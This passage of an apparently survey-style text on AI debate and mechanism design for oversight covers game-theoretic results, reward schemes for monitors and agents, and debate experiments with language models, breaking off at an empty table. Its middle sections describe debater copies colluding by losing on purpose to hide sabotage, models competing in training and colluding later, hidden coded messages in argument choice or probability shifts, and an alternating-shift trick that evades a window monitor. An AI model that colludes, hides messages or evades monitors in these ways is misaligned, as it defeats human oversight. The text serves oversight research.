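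The same opposition between experts that ruins cheap talk forces disclosure here, because either expert can order the accurate test, which debaters limited to cheap talk cannot do. Each expert can therefore guarantee itself the payoff it would get under full information, and neither can get more because the game is zero-sum. If the tests left any doubt that mattered, one expert would gain from it and the other would want to remove it.

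What the experts reveal also depends on how they are rewarded. Suppose the maker's payoff were the regulator's final probability that the drug works, and the rival's payoff were the negative of this. By Bayes' rule, that probability would average 30% whatever tests they chose, so both experts would be indifferent between tests and might reveal nothing. Debaters are in the same position if they are rewarded by the judge's stated probability rather than by a win-or-lose verdict.

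In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) compare what competing experts reveal with what the same experts would reveal if they acted together to maximise their total payoff. Competition never reveals less, whatever the experts want, if the set of available tests is *Blackwell-connected*. This means that, whatever the others reveal, each expert can alone bring about any more informative outcome that the whole group could produce. If this condition fails, competition reveals less for some expert preferences.

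Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), the working-paper version, gives an example of such a failure. Two firms each sell a drug, and each can reveal only how well its own drug works. If neither does so, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both do, each sells to 34%. But if only one does, it sells to 20% and its competitor to 40%, so both keep quiet. If each firm could also test the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

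The paper also shows that strictly zero-sum experts who share a Blackwell-connected set of tests, and who do not randomise, reveal as much as those tests allow in every equilibrium. Two debaters who can both search and quote the same documents come close to sharing a set of tests, but a debater that wrote a program and a critic that cannot run it do not.

### Whether AI debaters resemble these experts

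The experts in these models choose their tests before learning the answer, whereas AI debaters usually know which side they must defend and much of the evidence. A drug maker who already knew the drug was useless would not order an accurate trial. Ravindran and Cui's result usually still holds if the experts have some private knowledge, but only if that knowledge leaves each of them in real doubt. When both know the truth, Milgrom and Roberts' argument is more relevant. The side that is right wants a decisive test if there is one, so neither side has to commit to a test in advance.

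Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, suggest that AI developers commit to a model's behavior when they deploy it, because its fixed weights determine how it will respond in any conversation. They assume that the user knows how each system will behave and chooses the best response. A real judge cannot read this behavior from the weights, but can learn some of it by testing the systems on questions with known answers.

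Fixing a model's weights also doesn't make it candid. If the judge's verdict rule stays the same while the debaters train, a debater that becomes more candid earns no extra trust, and one that learns to lie when its case is weak wins more often. Developers would then deploy a model whose statements are still cheap talk. Training rewards candour only if the judge notices it and trusts the model's statements more.

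A debater that asks for a program to be run in front of the judge is a closer match. The debater cannot alter the output, but if it can run the program privately first, it will request only the tests that favour its side. Developers could prevent this by recording every test, or by making both debaters choose their tests before either can run any.

Two other assumptions fit debate badly. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the experts move at the same time. When experts take turns, one may withhold useful information because revealing it would lead the other to reveal something worse. They also assume that no expert can bury another's information under useless messages, but an obfuscated argument can do almost exactly that.

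### Collusion between debaters

Two debaters in a zero-sum game cannot both gain by cooperating, so to collude they need an aim that the game's payoffs leave out. For example, both might be copies of a model whose aim is to keep a piece of sabotage unnoticed.

Suppose the copy on the right side of a debate would win 90% of the time if it tried. If it considered this debate alone, it would lose on purpose only if a false verdict were worth more to it than the 0.9 of a win it gives up. But if the developer assigns sides at random over many debates and the copy on the right side always loses on purpose, each copy still wins half its debates on average, the same as if both had tried, and every verdict is wrong. Two human experts would find this agreement hard to keep, since each could break it and win, but copies of one model may not need an agreement.

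Ordinary training discourages such collusion. A copy on the correct side gets no reward if it gives in and an average reward of 0.9 if it tries, so reinforcement learning favours trying. But this pressure ends with training, so a model could compete properly during training and collude later, when people rely on its debates to supervise other work. To guard against this, developers could mix in questions whose answers they know, or use a different company's model as the opponent. In the sensitive-debate protocol, a program that picks sub-claims at random would have no aims of its own and so no reason to collude.

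### Honest arguments with another purpose

A debater can also pursue an outside aim without help and without saying anything false. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose it is, and A has several true arguments that would win. A can choose the ones that also suggest neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict, but A has also influenced what the judge thinks about the cause, which nobody asked about.

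The four guarantees cover the answer and the verdict, but not A's choice among winning arguments. When several arguments win equally often, even a very weak preference about something other than winning will determine which one A uses. The choice can also carry a coded message. If A has 16 equally good arguments, its choice can answer four yes-or-no questions for anyone who knows the code. Another copy of the model might read the message and could use it to coordinate with A.

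Holland and colleagues prove a formal version of this for the doubly-efficient protocol, in which A estimates a probability at each step. A knows the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question and shifts every estimate slightly up for yes or down for no. If the shift is small enough, an honest B has no grounds to challenge it, and A's chance of winning hardly changes. The shifts still affect the answers the protocol draws at random, so a long enough transcript reveals the hidden answer.

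With the theorem's constants, this channel is very slow. Even for the computations least sensitive to human judgement, the shift must stay below about 0.04 percentage points. If every step were otherwise 50/50, a reader would need nearly six million steps to guess the hidden answer correctly 98% of the time. Choosing among true arguments in ordinary language could convey much more in a single turn, but the theorem doesn't measure that.

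As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let B object when A's estimates lean in one direction over a window of recent steps. Random errors mostly cancel out over a window, but a steady lean remains. A window of 100 steps can therefore expose a lean about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable from a single step. In their theorem, an honest A with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an A whose lean is large enough for the window to detect wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to examine 100 steps instead of one.

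A could evade the check by shifting its estimates up on odd steps and down on even steps to mean yes, and doing the reverse to mean no. The average lean would be zero either way, but a reader who knew the pattern could still tell the two apart. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied. They also suggest limiting who can read transcripts, shortening debates, or changing how precisely debaters report probabilities. Developers could also require A to present its evidence in a fixed order, but A might then run out of turns before reaching its strongest argument.

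## Rewards other than winning

A minister has to take the spender's wishes as they are, but developers choose what to reward an AI system for, even if training doesn't always produce the aims they intended. They could therefore try to change the speakers' aims instead of looking for better evidence or a better judge. Some recent proposals set systems with different aims against each other, or tie one system's reward to what another reports or does. Another proposal asks the debaters to cooperate.

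### Several systems with different biases

Collina and colleagues ask when several misaligned AI systems can serve a user as well as one perfectly aligned system would. In one example, a doctor consults two systems built by drug companies. There are two drugs, only one of which will cure the patient, and both systems know which. Each system gains 1 if the doctor picks the right drug and 2 if the doctor picks the drug its owner makes.

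| Doctor's choice | System A's payoff | System B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, which is right | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Drug A, which is wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Drug B, which is right | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Drug B, which is wrong | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each system prefers its owner's drug, regardless of which drug is right. But these commercial interests cancel out when the systems' rewards are added together, so the total depends only on whether the doctor chooses the right drug.

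As in Bayesian persuasion, each developer commits to its system's behaviour in advance, and the doctor makes the best use of the systems. Suppose that in some equilibrium the doctor sometimes errs. The expected total is then below 4, so at least one system gets less than it would if the doctor always chose correctly. That system would gain by switching to telling the doctor which drug is right. So the doctor makes no mistakes in any equilibrium.

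The general condition is that some weighted average of the systems' payoffs, with nonnegative weights, plus a constant, is within *ε* of the user's payoff for every action and state. Payoffs run from 0 to 1. If this holds and a perfectly aligned system could lead the user to the best action, then in every equilibrium the user gets at least what that system would provide, minus 2*ε*. The user doesn't need to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

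With cheap talk, the same two systems would tell the doctor nothing, because each would rather sell its owner's drug than see the patient cured. Commitment changes this, even when the systems' interest in the patient is tiny, because the theorem still holds if the weights add up to more than 1. But the incentive to be honest is then tiny too. If each system gained only 0.01 from a correct choice and the doctor erred 10% of the time, a system might gain as little as 0.001 by switching to the truth, compared with 2 for a sale, and training could easily miss an incentive that small.

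The condition fails for two debaters who care only about winning. Suppose A's victory has weight *w*ₐ and B's has weight *w*ᵦ. The weighted sum then favours a verdict for A by *w*ₐ − *w*ᵦ, whichever answer is right. The judge's own payoff favours A by 1 when A is right and by −1 when B is right. Any fixed number differs from one of these by at least 1, so *ε* is at least ½, and the theorem guarantees only the ideal payoff minus 1, which is no guarantee. Such debaters may still reveal the truth, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Ravindran and Cui's zero-sum experts, for example, do so without meeting it.

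Collina and colleagues also prove a version in which the user tries every system and then uses only the best one. The user would choose a system that switched to ideal behaviour, so the same argument works even when no system could lead the user to the best action every time.

Another version covers a user who reports their beliefs honestly throughout and usually picks the action that looks best. It also requires the user's information to overlap with the systems' in a particular way. The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Even with two actions and an *ε* of zero, it guarantees the user a payoff within 0.3 of the best possible only after about 10²² rounds of conversation.

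### Whether real systems' errors cancel

The condition might hold because developers all try to match the user's wishes but make different errors. If each system's payoff equals the user's on average and the errors are independent, Collina and colleagues show that a large enough group will probably satisfy the condition. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires 415 systems to bring *ε* down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. However, systems trained on similar data are likely to share errors, which don't cancel out.

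Their experiments test how closely a weighted average can match its target. In one, GPT-4.1 mini stands in for the user and scores 1,000 moral scenarios, then scores them again under 100 reworded versions of its instructions, which represent imperfect attempts at alignment. The best weighted average of the 100 versions has a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version. For films, where the target is the average rating given by real people, the reduction is about 71%. An unweighted average of the AI film raters does worse than the best single rater, so the weights matter. Combinations of nine language models also match individual people's answers to opinion polls better than the best single model does.

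These results support the idea that errors partly cancel, but the theorem's *ε* is the largest error, not the average. A combination that is exact on 99 questions and wrong by 0.5 on the hundredth has a mean squared error of 0.0025 but an *ε* of 0.5. Collina and colleagues point out that, when the user picks one system, errors matter only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under ideal advice.

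Collina and colleagues also calculate equilibria for small games with up to six systems. The user always does at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and adding a second system usually improves the user's result significantly. The calculations start from tables of payoffs, so they do not show whether trained language models would reach these equilibria. Collina and colleagues add that cheap-talk models may become more relevant as AI systems retain more memory between conversations, because fixed rules will then describe the systems less well.

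### Scoring agents on reports about each other

Collina and colleagues take the systems' preferences as given. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) let a designer add rewards to preferences the designer doesn't know. Their agents act as well as advise, as an AI system does when it runs code or places trades.

In one of their examples, a situation is equally likely to be good or bad, and two agents each see a private signal. Both see "high" in a good situation, but in a bad one a randomly chosen agent sees "low" and the other sees "high". The human wants both agents to act if the situation is good and neither to act if it is bad, but each agent always prefers to act.

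The designer can use the fact that an agent's signal changes what it expects the other to have seen. An agent that sees "low" is certain that the other saw "high", while an agent that sees "high" gives this a probability of ⅔. The designer treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and scores it as twice the probability given to what the other reports, minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This gives the following scores:

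| | Other agent reports "high" | Other agent reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports "high"** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports "low"** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that sees "high" scores 5/9 on average by reporting it and 1/3 by lying, while an agent that sees "low" scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by lying. Honesty gains 2/9 in both cases. The designer tells the agents to act only if both report "high", cancels their private gain from acting, and imposes an unlimited penalty for disobedience. The agents then do exactly what the human wants, and nobody has to find out whether the situation was good.

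Bergemann and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind can bring about any behaviour the agents are capable of, but the conditions are demanding. The designer must know what each type of agent believes about the others, different types must have different beliefs, and the rewards must outweigh whatever the agents privately want. In the example, the two types' beliefs differ by 33 percentage points. If they differed by only one point, the designer would have to multiply the scores by about 1,100 to create the same incentive.

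The result also shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, not that it is the only one. Suppose one agent always reports "low" and the other always reports "high". The first scores 1 and would score 7/9 if it switched. The second scores 1/9 and would score −1 if it switched. Neither gains by switching, so this is also an equilibrium, and in it neither agent ever acts, even in a good situation. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out such equilibria to future work.

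The problem is clearest when two debaters both know the right answer. The same formula gives each of them 1 when their reports match and −1 when they don't, so they score as well by both naming A every time as by both telling the truth. Peer scoring may still be useful in practice. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which it recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost when they were trained to deceive.

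### Coupling two agents' rewards

A designer can also make each agent's reward depend on the other's action. Suppose two agents see a number *θ* and each chooses an action. The human wants both actions to equal *θ* and loses the sum of the squared errors. Agent 1's favourite action is *θ* + 0.3 and agent 2's is *θ* − 0.3, and each loses the squared distance between its action and its favourite. Without such a reward, each agent takes its favourite action, and the human loses 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

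The human knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are. Bergemann and colleagues' formula then penalises both agents by a multiple of the squared difference between their actions. With one choice of multiple, agent 1's payoff is

−(*a*₁ − *θ* − 0.3)² − 4.5(*a*₁ − *a*₂)²

and agent 2's is the same with its own action and bias. In equilibrium, agent 1 chooses *θ* + 0.03 and agent 2 chooses *θ* − 0.03. At that point, moving 0.01 closer to its favourite would gain agent 1 about as much as the larger penalty would take away. The human's loss falls to 0.0018, a hundredth of what it was, and a larger multiple would reduce it further.

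The human never observes *θ* or either bias. The penalty brings the actions together, and they end up near *θ* only because the biases cancel. If the biases were 0.3 and −0.1, the same penalty would produce actions of *θ* + 0.12 and *θ* + 0.08, close to the average bias of 0.1. If both were 0.3, the agents would already agree and the penalty would change nothing. Two copies of one model are more likely to share a bias than to have opposite biases.

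Bergemann and colleagues can handle biases that are not equal and opposite if the human knows one agent's bias as a decreasing function of the other's. The gap between the actions then shows what both biases are, and the rewards correct for them. They describe the case with no such function as an open problem.

The method also requires agents who care about *θ*. Suppose instead that agent 1 gained 1 for each unit it raised its action, and agent 2 gained 1 for each unit it lowered its own. With the same penalty, agent 1 would choose an action exactly 1/9 higher than agent 2's, but the two actions could be anywhere, since neither agent would care about *θ*. Speakers who only want to win cause the same problem for Krishna and Morgan's rebuttal.

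### A weak monitor that sets the rewards

In Bergemann and colleagues' last example, a weak monitor regulates a strong actor. The actor sees a number *θ*, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and wants to choose *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The human wants it to choose *θ*. The monitor doesn't know *θ* but knows *b*, perhaps from reading the actor's written reasoning. The monitor may also have its own bias, *w*.

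The human decides how much power the monitor has. It may only be able to approve the actor or reject it, in which case the action defaults to 0.5. It may be able to limit which actions the actor can take, or to set the actor's rewards. If the monitor's bias is 0.1, the human's expected losses are as follows:

| Monitor's power | Actor has no bias | Actor's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
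| Limit the permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

To control the biased actor through rewards, the monitor deducts 0.4 from the actor's reward for each unit by which it raises its action. The actor then chooses *θ* + 0.1, which is the monitor's preferred action. More power helps the monitor both correct the actor and impose its own bias. With these numbers, the human should let the monitor set the rewards if the probability that the actor is biased is above about 12%, and should let it only approve or reject if that probability is below about 9%.

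The human can avoid this trade-off by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules. Each schedule corrects one possible bias, so the monitor chooses a schedule by reporting the actor's bias. The schedules also permit two absurd actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8, and reward them just enough to tempt an actor whose bias the monitor has misreported. Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3 and the monitor reports 0.2, hoping to get *θ* + 0.1. The actor chooses *θ* + 0.1 when *θ* is below 0.9, but chooses 1.8 when *θ* is above 0.9. The monitor loses 0.056 on average by lying and 0.01 by telling the truth. It therefore reports the bias correctly, the actor chooses *θ*, and the human loses nothing.

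The human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias, but the monitor must know the actor's bias precisely. If the monitor mistakenly believed that the actor's bias was 0.25, the actor would choose 1.8 whenever *θ* was above 0.95, and the human would lose about 0.036. If the monitor could set any reward, the human would lose 0.0225 from the same mistake.

This scheme relies on a weak monitor to measure the stronger system's preferences, whereas debate relies on a weak judge to assess arguments about the answer. Measuring preferences may be easier if the system's written reasoning reflects them faithfully. But measuring them accurately enough to set these rewards would be very difficult, and a system that knew its rewards depended on its reasoning would have an incentive to disguise that reasoning.

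### A collaborative protocol

Chen and colleagues keep the debate format but change the debaters' goal. In their protocol, *ColMAD*, two language models first answer a question separately. If they agree, the protocol accepts their answer without a debate. If they disagree, each defends its own answer, but their instructions describe the task as a joint search for the truth. Each debater proposes tests that could settle the question and applies them to both sides. It must also quote evidence, acknowledge the opponent's strongest correct point, name a possible flaw in its own argument and state its confidence. A program marks which quotations match the source exactly, and a judge then decides.

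The main experiments use ReaLMistake, a benchmark in which models look for errors in answers written by GPT-4. It has 140 answers for each of three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets certain requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and saying whether a question is answerable. Chen and colleagues compare ColMAD with a competitive protocol and with one in which the models try to reach a consensus. They score each on *F2*, which penalises missed errors more heavily than false alarms. If *P* is the share of flagged answers that contain errors and *R* is the share of errors flagged, F2 is 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*), here multiplied by 100.

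The table gives average scores over ten runs. The first model named in each pair is also the judge.

| Debaters | ColMAD | Competitive | Consensus | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini | 83.1 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 79.4 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 79.8 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 77.3 |

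ColMAD beats the competitive protocol by 12 to 37 points, but it leads consensus by less than 3 points, and with one pair it does worse than GPT-4o mini alone. Chen and colleagues report that swapping the judge changes ColMAD's score by 0.03 points and the competitive protocol's by 22.88. The contrast is smaller in the ten-run averages, where exchanging the roles of GPT-4o mini and Llama changes ColMAD's score by 0.45 and the competitive protocol's by 8.94.

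The scores are hard to interpret because about 62% of the benchmark's answers contain errors. A program that flagged every answer would score about 89, higher than any protocol in the table. The competitive protocol scores badly largely because it misses errors, so some of ColMAD's advantage may come from flagging answers more readily. Other evidence suggests this is not the whole explanation. On questions where the models disagreed, an independent rater found the largest share of supported claims in ColMAD's transcripts and the largest share of contradicted claims in the competitive ones.

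The experiments also don't isolate the effect of a different reward. Nobody trained the debaters, so neither protocol rewarded them for anything, and the experiments compare two sets of instructions. The quotation checks seem to matter little, since removing them in a single-run test lowers ColMAD's score only from 86.20 to 86.15. Also removing the confidence statements and the search for flaws in one's own argument lowers it only to 85.58. Skipping debates when the models agree also improves the competitive protocol's score, but it stays below ColMAD's. But the instructions differ in several other ways, such as whether debaters are told to test both sides and adopt an opponent's valid points.

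ColMAD does best with two different models of similar ability. When both debaters and the judge are GPT-4o mini, it scores 80.9, compared with 82.2 for GPT-4o mini alone. With the same debaters and a much weaker judge, Mistral 7B, it scores 74.4. The setup with the weaker judge is the closest to scalable oversight. In the main experiments, the judge is as capable as one of the debaters, so those experiments mostly test whether two models can pool information.

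Results on other tasks vary. On 30 competition maths problems, two small models using ColMAD solve six at the largest budget, while the better of the two solves four alone. At smaller budgets, ColMAD solves only three. On a test of harmful requests, attacks succeed less than 1% of the time against ColMAD and between 7% and 30% against the competitive protocol.

### What a cooperative reward has to measure

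In Chen and colleagues' theory, each debater's reward is the *mutual information* between its message and the right answer, which is the average amount by which the message reduces uncertainty about that answer. They suggest training debaters on this reward. They conclude that collaboration is at least as good as competition, but they compare the best equilibrium under collaboration with the worst under competition.

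Mutual information also doesn't distinguish honesty from consistent lying. A debater that always named the wrong answer would provide as much information as one that always named the right one, because anyone who knew its habit could reverse its answers. But a judge who didn't know about the habit would be wrong every time.

A defender of debate can object that developers cannot calculate this reward without knowing the right answers, and that if they knew the answers, they could train a model on them directly. Otherwise, they have to reward something they can observe, such as how certain the judge becomes. But if both debaters gain from the judge's certainty, neither has a reason to correct a judge who is confidently wrong, whereas in an ordinary debate the losing side has one.

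A partial answer is to check a small random sample of verdicts. Suppose winning is worth 1 and developers can establish the right answer to one question in 100. They could give both debaters a reward of 101 whenever a checked verdict was correct. A correct verdict would then be worth 1.01 to each debater on average, slightly more than winning, so each would rather lose than win with a wrong verdict. This gives debaters the interest in a correct verdict that the value argument requires, even if developers don't know most of the answers.

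In 99 debates out of 100, however, training would still reinforce whatever won, and the rare large rewards would make the training signal very noisy. The checks must also be right. If the experts who check the sample share a mistaken belief, both debaters gain by supporting it rather than challenging it.

Rewarding debaters for winning also requires reliable checks, but easier ones. When two debaters narrow a dispute to one step, the judge has to get only that step right, whereas rewarding correct verdicts requires someone to know the answer to the whole question. Cooperative rewards are therefore most practical for questions that developers can eventually settle, such as whether a program passes its tests or a forecast comes true. For questions that nobody can settle independently, developers would have to hope that debaters trained on questions that can be settled remained cooperative.

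## What experiments have measured

In theory, whether debate helps a judge depends on what the judge can check, how well the judge understands the evidence, and whether a debater can argue as well for a falsehood as for the truth. Researchers have tested all three with people and with language models. In most of the experiments, they told a language model which answer to defend but didn't train it to win. The results therefore show how particular models argue when instructed, and optimal debaters might behave differently.

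### A story the judge cannot read

The first experiments used human debaters and were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one or two turns about reading-comprehension questions, and the debates did not make judges significantly more accurate, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained much better results with AI debaters that had information the judge lacked. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story several thousand words long and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text exactly. The judge was told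 to trust only marked quotations.

Without help, AI judges picked the right answer 48% of the time and human judges 60%, where guessing would give 50%. After a debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between that judge and the unaided AI judges.

This fits the theory of hard evidence. A debater with the right answer can usually find lines that support it, while a debater with the wrong answer has to rely on lines that only seem to. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the benefit may therefore come from debaters finding the relevant lines rather than helping the judge reason about them.

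Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by having a model write several versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive speakers made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. No one challenges a consultant who defends the wrong answer, so greater skill helps it mislead the judge. In a debate the opponent becomes more skilful too, and choosing the best version helped the models more when they were defending the right answer. Milgrom and Roberts' naive judge likewise needs an opponent who will mention what the first speaker left out.

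### Problems the judge can see

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) extended these experiments to maths, coding, logic and tasks involving images, where the judge could see the same material as the debaters. The gains over consultancy were smaller, according to Elasky and colleagues. Carro and colleagues add that debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

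In their own experiments, Elasky and colleagues tested when debate does help such a judge. A strong model, the proposer, writes a program for a competition problem or solves a visual puzzle from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2. A critic, played by the same model, says whether the answer is right and argues for its view. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles.

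The researchers score judges on *macro-F1*, the average of one F1 score for wrong answers and another for right answers. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of them that the judge catches with how often the judge is right when it calls an answer wrong. The score for right answers is calculated the same way. Because macro-F1 averages the two, a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

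| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 |

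The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The gain in the first row depends partly on the prompt's wording, since a simpler prompt halved it to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing how often judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before.

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles but still made good use of a critic. Elasky and colleagues find that, for a pairing to succeed, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to test what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and neither held in the other two. This explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on only five pairings and could easily be wrong. The minimum level of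 judge ability mentioned earlier comes from a later account by Elasky and colleagues, which adds maths problems.

Both conditions are consistent with the theory, in which a speaker is useful only if they know something the judge does not and the judge can recognise proof of it. But Elasky and colleagues in effect measured the value of an independent second opinion, not of competition for a verdict, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and both could win.

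Rebuttals also made no measurable difference. A critic can often refute a program with a single input on which it fails, which leaves little to add in further rounds. Rebuttals should matter more when an error lies many steps deep in an argument, so this result may not count against protocols in which debaters narrow a dispute over many rounds.

### Judges with mistaken beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges already held mainstream views of the disease, and half were sceptical of those views. Two copies of GPT-4o, with reference sources to cite, debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at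 random. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptical and mainstream judges both gained about seven points from debate, but consultancy raised the sceptics' accuracy by 5 points and lowered the mainstream judges' by 7.5. Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

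Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text and no program to check what they said. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

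The human result is encouraging but less certain than it looks. The percentages come from 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. Judges who began at 41.3% would gain almost nine points just by ignoring their initial beliefs and guessing at random. A group of 92 people guessing at random would do at least as well as the judges did after debate about 9% of the time. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance.

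AI judges usually answered correctly before seeing any arguments, probably because the facts were in their training data. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not assigned them a belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

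Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant, and the average change across the five is 0.05 percentage points. Three small open models became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

According to the value argument, optimal debaters with nothing but cheap talk cannot improve on what the judge already knows. The averages for the five larger judges match this prediction but do not confirm it, because the debaters were not optimal and some judges had little room to improve. The human judges and those in Rahman and colleagues' study did gain something. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Optimal debaters would supply convincing falsehoods as readily as facts, so this explanation works only if the models were worse at inventing falsehoods than at reporting facts.

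Combining several human judges improved accuracy. When small groups of people voted after reading a debate, with more weight on confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not improve accuracy significantly. Most of these panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which probably make many of the same mistakes, and the earlier formula for correlated errors predicts little benefit from adding such judges.

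### Why beating consultancy is not enough

Many papers compare debate with consultancy. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for training on human feedback, where a person judges one model's answer and nobody argues against it. But a judge may do worse after hearing a consultant than before, so debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge.

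Suppose that a consultant argues for the right answer half the time. If a judge accepts its answer with probability *r* when it is right and *w* when it is wrong, the judge is correct with probability

½*r* + ½(1 − *w*) = ½ + ½(*r* − *w*)

Rahman and colleagues' judges accepted the consultant's answer in 84% of sessions where it was right and 63% of sessions where it was wrong. The formula gives an accuracy of about 60%, which matches the observed figure. Before hearing the consultant, the judges were right 61.4% of the time. If a consultant were so persuasive that judges always believed it, the judges would be right exactly 50% of the time, however much they knew beforehand.

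The next table gives the judges' accuracy without help, then with it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the unaided figures come from separate judgments made without a transcript.

| Judges | Evidence | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, AI | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 48% → 76% | 48% → 54% |
| Khan and colleagues, people | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
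| Rahman and colleagues, people | Speakers cite reference sources | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | None beyond the speakers' claims | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | None beyond the speakers' claims | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |

In the last row, Claude was about two points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but it would have been more accurate without either.

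Final scores can also exaggerate debate's advantage when the two groups start with different scores. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges. Debate raised scores by 6.9 points, consultancy lowered them by 7.5, and the remaining 0.8 was a difference that existed beforehand. Among sceptical judges, debate's advantage was 4.7 points, of which 2.7 existed beforehand. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the sceptics' result is not statistically significant.

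Assigning the consultant's answer at random also understates how well judges would do with an honest adviser. Suppose a model knows the right answer to 90% of questions. A judge who always believed it would be right 90% of the time if it gave its own answers, but only half the time if researchers made it defend the wrong answer in half the sessions. Random assignment is still a fair test of whether judges can resist a deceptive adviser. Elasky and colleagues avoid the understatement by letting the proposer defend its own answer, which makes the gains they report over consultancy more convincing.

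The right comparison for developers is between debate and whatever they would otherwise use. If they would otherwise have an AI judge read an answer without a debate, debate has to do better than that. The comparison should also account for computing, because a debate uses more of it than a single answer does, and the developer could use the difference to run a stronger judge.

### When a few checks made judges worse

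A little checking lowered the judge's accuracy in a small, informal experiment that one person posted on an online forum. This is surprising because theory gives checking a central role. A language model wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right and a wrong answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times. The judge could not read the description, but could ask another model that could read it a few yes-or-no questions about the debaters' claims. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

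| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
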